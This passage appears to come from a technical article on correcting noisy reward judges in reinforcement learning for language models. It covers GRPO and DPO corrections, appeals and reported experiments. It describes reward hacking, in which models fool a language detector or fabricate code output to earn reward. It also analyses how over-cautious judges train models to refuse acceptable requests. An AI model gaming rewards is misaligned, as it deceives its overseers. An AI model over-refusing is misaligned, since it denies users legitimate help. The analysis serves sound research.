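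A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1 / 0.68, or 1.47. This resembles raising the learning rate, but it also strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which discourages the student from drifting away from its starting point. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training then settles at a lower accuracy. In Dr. GRPO, a developer could restore the balance just as well by cutting the penalty to 68% of its usual size.

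For standard GRPO, they divide the corrected reward by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. This changes how much weight each prompt gets. The table shows their formula applied to the judge above.

| Share of the student's answers that are acceptable | Strength of the uncorrected update, relative to error-free rewards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 72% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 90% | 42% |
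| 99% | 15% |

The correction matters most on prompts the student already handles well, where most rejections are false negatives. Even there, it changes only the size of the average update, not which answers training favors. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so it has no threshold that unequal error rates could shift.

### Forward correction and appeals

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive both a backward correction and a forward one that needs only the false-negative rate. The forward version weights each answer's contribution to the update so that the average update points in the same direction as with error-free rewards. For the judge above, one set of weights that does this is +0.30 for an answer that passes and −0.70 for one that the judge rejects:

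- acceptable answers: 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0
- harmful answers: 0.02 × 0.30 − 0.98 × 0.70 = −0.68

Harmful answers become less likely, so acceptable ones become more likely. The false-positive rate affects only how large this shift is, so the method doesn't need to know it. Forward correction also avoids dividing by the slope, 1 − ρ_s − ρ_u, so its weights stay moderate when the judge is poor.

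In this simple form, the weights equal the observed reward minus 0.70. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, so the uncorrected average update already points in the right direction if the errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

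Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training with an appeals step, in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough.

For example, suppose the over-cautious judge scores 1,000 answers, half of them acceptable. It passes 360 and rejects 640, including 150 acceptable ones. A recheck of 64 rejections would overturn about 15, which scales up to 150. If we treat all the answers that passed as acceptable, the estimated false-negative rate is 150 / (360 + 150), or 0.29. But rechecking with a second model that reacts to the same alarming words and overturns only half of the wrongful rejections would lower the estimate to 0.17.

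An appeal can also restore an individual answer's reward, which helps even when errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe one such system, TinyV, which rechecks an answer only if the rule-based checker rejects it. TinyV improved math results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. This approach seems well suited to an over-cautious judge, because most of the judge's errors are rejections.

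### Results on math and code

Gupta and Joshi also summarize experiments by Cai and colleagues. On a set of math problems, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. When the team added false negatives that depended on an answer's format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains over the rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

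El Mansouri and colleagues measured the error rates of existing judges on 20% of their training questions, after changing half of the correct answers to wrong ones. They then trained small models with Dr. GRPO on the remaining questions, using those judges for rewards. One judge, AceMath, has error rates close to those of the over-cautious judge above.

| Judge and task | False positives | False negatives | Student | Uncorrected accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
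|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, math | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath, math | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge, math | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3 0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge, math | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama 3.2 1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B judge, code | 53.0% | 23.3% | Qwen3 0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Mistral 7B judge, code | 53.0% | 23.3% | Llama 3.2 1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

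Accuracy rose in every row, but some of the gains may be due to chance. In standard GRPO, correcting the reward without also adjusting the standard deviation should have no effect. When El Mansouri and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with the Llama judge and rose by 0.8 points with AceMath. If those changes are ordinary variation between training runs, a gain of 2 points could be too.

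The correction also seems to do more than remove noise. With artificial error rates of 10% and 20%, the corrected Llama student reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for a student trained on error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Stronger updates relative to the KL penalty could also explain the gain, and a comparison with an uncorrected run at a lower penalty would help separate the two explanations.

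### Slower learning or reversed learning

If random errors leave the average direction of training unchanged, they should mainly slow it down. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for GRPO. In its model, the outcome depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is the same quantity as the slope. If this difference is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer. If it is zero, training drifts without improving the student, and if it is negative, training makes the student worse. The over-cautious judge has a true-positive rate of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, so the difference is 0.68 and the student should still learn.

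They tested this on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. They flipped the verdicts at random, used no KL penalty, and averaged the results of five runs of 1,410 steps each.

| True-positive minus false-positive rate | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
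| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear, but these runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which used school math problems, the accuracy gap persisted even when the models sampled many more answers per prompt.

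At a difference of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same pattern in math, where 10% false negatives lowered GRPO's average score from 48.4 to 47.8 and 10% false positives lowered it to 46.8. This seems reassuring for over-cautious judges, but which error does more harm may depend on how often the student is already right.

In Rad and colleagues' formula, learning speed is proportional to the difference between the two rates divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a student that is right 13% of the time, as in the coding test, learning is 2.3 times as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. For a student that is right 95% of the time, learning is instead 3.7 times as fast with the false positives. Harmlessness training may well start closer to the second case, since a chatbot's answers to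 most prompts are already acceptable.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Real judges make errors that depend on the answer, and the student can learn to trigger or avoid them. The coding experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used new random errors each time the student saw a prompt, so they don't show what happens when a judge consistently misjudges the same kinds of answers.

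Egashira and colleagues tested such blind spots by training a Qwen and an OLMo model on sums of decimal numbers and building faults into an otherwise perfect checker. With false negatives, both models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that misled the language detector.

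False positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, accuracy stopped improving early because nearly every answer earned a reward. Accuracy also leveled off when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and it collapsed when the word was "python", because the model wrote Python-like code and made up its output to earn the reward. The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. Rewarding a common pattern caused collapse if the pattern usually came with wrong answers, but only limited improvement if it came with right ones.

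Using a perfect checker at every tenth step mostly fixed the early leveling off, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

Naturally occurring false positives can have milder effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training did not amplify the errors of incomplete code tests, although close to half of the wrongly given reward went to code with real bugs. These bugs were concentrated in particular tasks, so an average error rate would hide them.

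Correction with average error rates also fails when the errors are tied to particular questions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced half of the reference answers in a math dataset with a model's own wrong answers. Forward correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, even when they gave it the true error rates. This is probably because a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake and rejects the correct answer every time, so training pushes the model toward the wrong answer on that question, however accurate the average rates are.

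The method was also tested on questions that ask a model to write a database query. People had made mistakes in 372 of the 600 reference queries. Student models trained with forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the repaired queries.

Errors may also cluster within the group of answers that GRPO compares. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same math problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. If a harm judge rejects every answer to a borderline prompt, all the advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt. If one answer is a refusal and the judge passes only that one, training favors the refusal.

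### Why refusals change the result

On math problems, a student can avoid a false negative by writing the same correct answer differently. With an over-cautious harm judge, the student can sometimes avoid one by using calmer wording, but refusing is easiest. If the developer wants an acceptable request answered, rewarding a refusal is a false positive. A judge that checks only for harm will pass nearly every refusal, so its false negatives on answers make refusing a more reliable way to earn reward.

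Suppose the judge passes 70% of acceptable answers and every refusal. In Rad and colleagues' terms, the true-positive rate for this choice is 0.70 and the false-positive rate is 1. The difference is −0.30, so training moves the model toward refusing.

The backward correction makes the gap larger. It raises the average reward for acceptable answers from 0.70 to 1, but it also raises the reward for refusals from 1 to 1.44:

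| | Acceptable answer | Refusal | Advantage of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Corrected reward | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.44 |

A separate reward for helpfulness could reverse the order, but with the corrected reward it would have to be worth more than 0.44 instead of 0.30. On borderline requests, where the judge in the running example rejects 77% of acceptable answers, the helpfulness reward would have to be worth more than 1.13. Standard GRPO rescales these differences without changing their order.

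Chatbots already refuse many borderline requests, so refusal is a common pattern that accompanies failure on those prompts. Patterns of this kind caused collapse in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. The safety training by Mu and colleagues is more direct evidence. With small graders, the model mostly learned to refuse, even though the reward also covered whether a refusal was appropriate.

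The finding that false negatives do little lasting harm may not carry over to harm judgments, because it comes from tasks with a checkable answer, where refusing earns nothing. A developer could recreate that condition by adding borderline prompts verified as safe to the training and giving refusals on them zero reward. A language model can recognize the refusals, and training can reuse each verified prompt many times. The prompts should also include harmful requests, where a refusal earns full reward.

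### Preference pairs

Some developers use the judge to choose the better of two responses and then train on the pairs with DPO. If the judge picks the wrong response with probability ε, backward correction gives a loss known as robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(pair as labeled) − ε · loss(pair reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Averaged over the judge's errors, the weighted loss equals the loss on correctly ordered pairs. As in supervised training, the negative weight can cause a large model to overfit individual labels.

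A single ε assumes that the judge is equally likely to make a mistake on any pair. An over-cautious judge more often prefers a refusal to a good answer than a harmful answer to a refusal, so it needs two rates. Suppose it wrongly picks the refusal in 30% of pairs where the answer is better, and wrongly picks the answer in 2% of pairs where the refusal is better. The weights are then the same as in the supervised example:

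- judge prefers the answer: 1.44 · loss(pair as labeled) − 0.44 · loss(pair reversed)
- judge prefers the refusal: 1.03 · loss(pair as labeled) − 0.03 · loss(pair reversed)

These weights treat refusals and answers differently, so they can change which response the student favors, unlike the corrected reward in GRPO. They still rely on errors being random within each kind of pair, so they can't correct a judge that always prefers a refusal on a certain topic.
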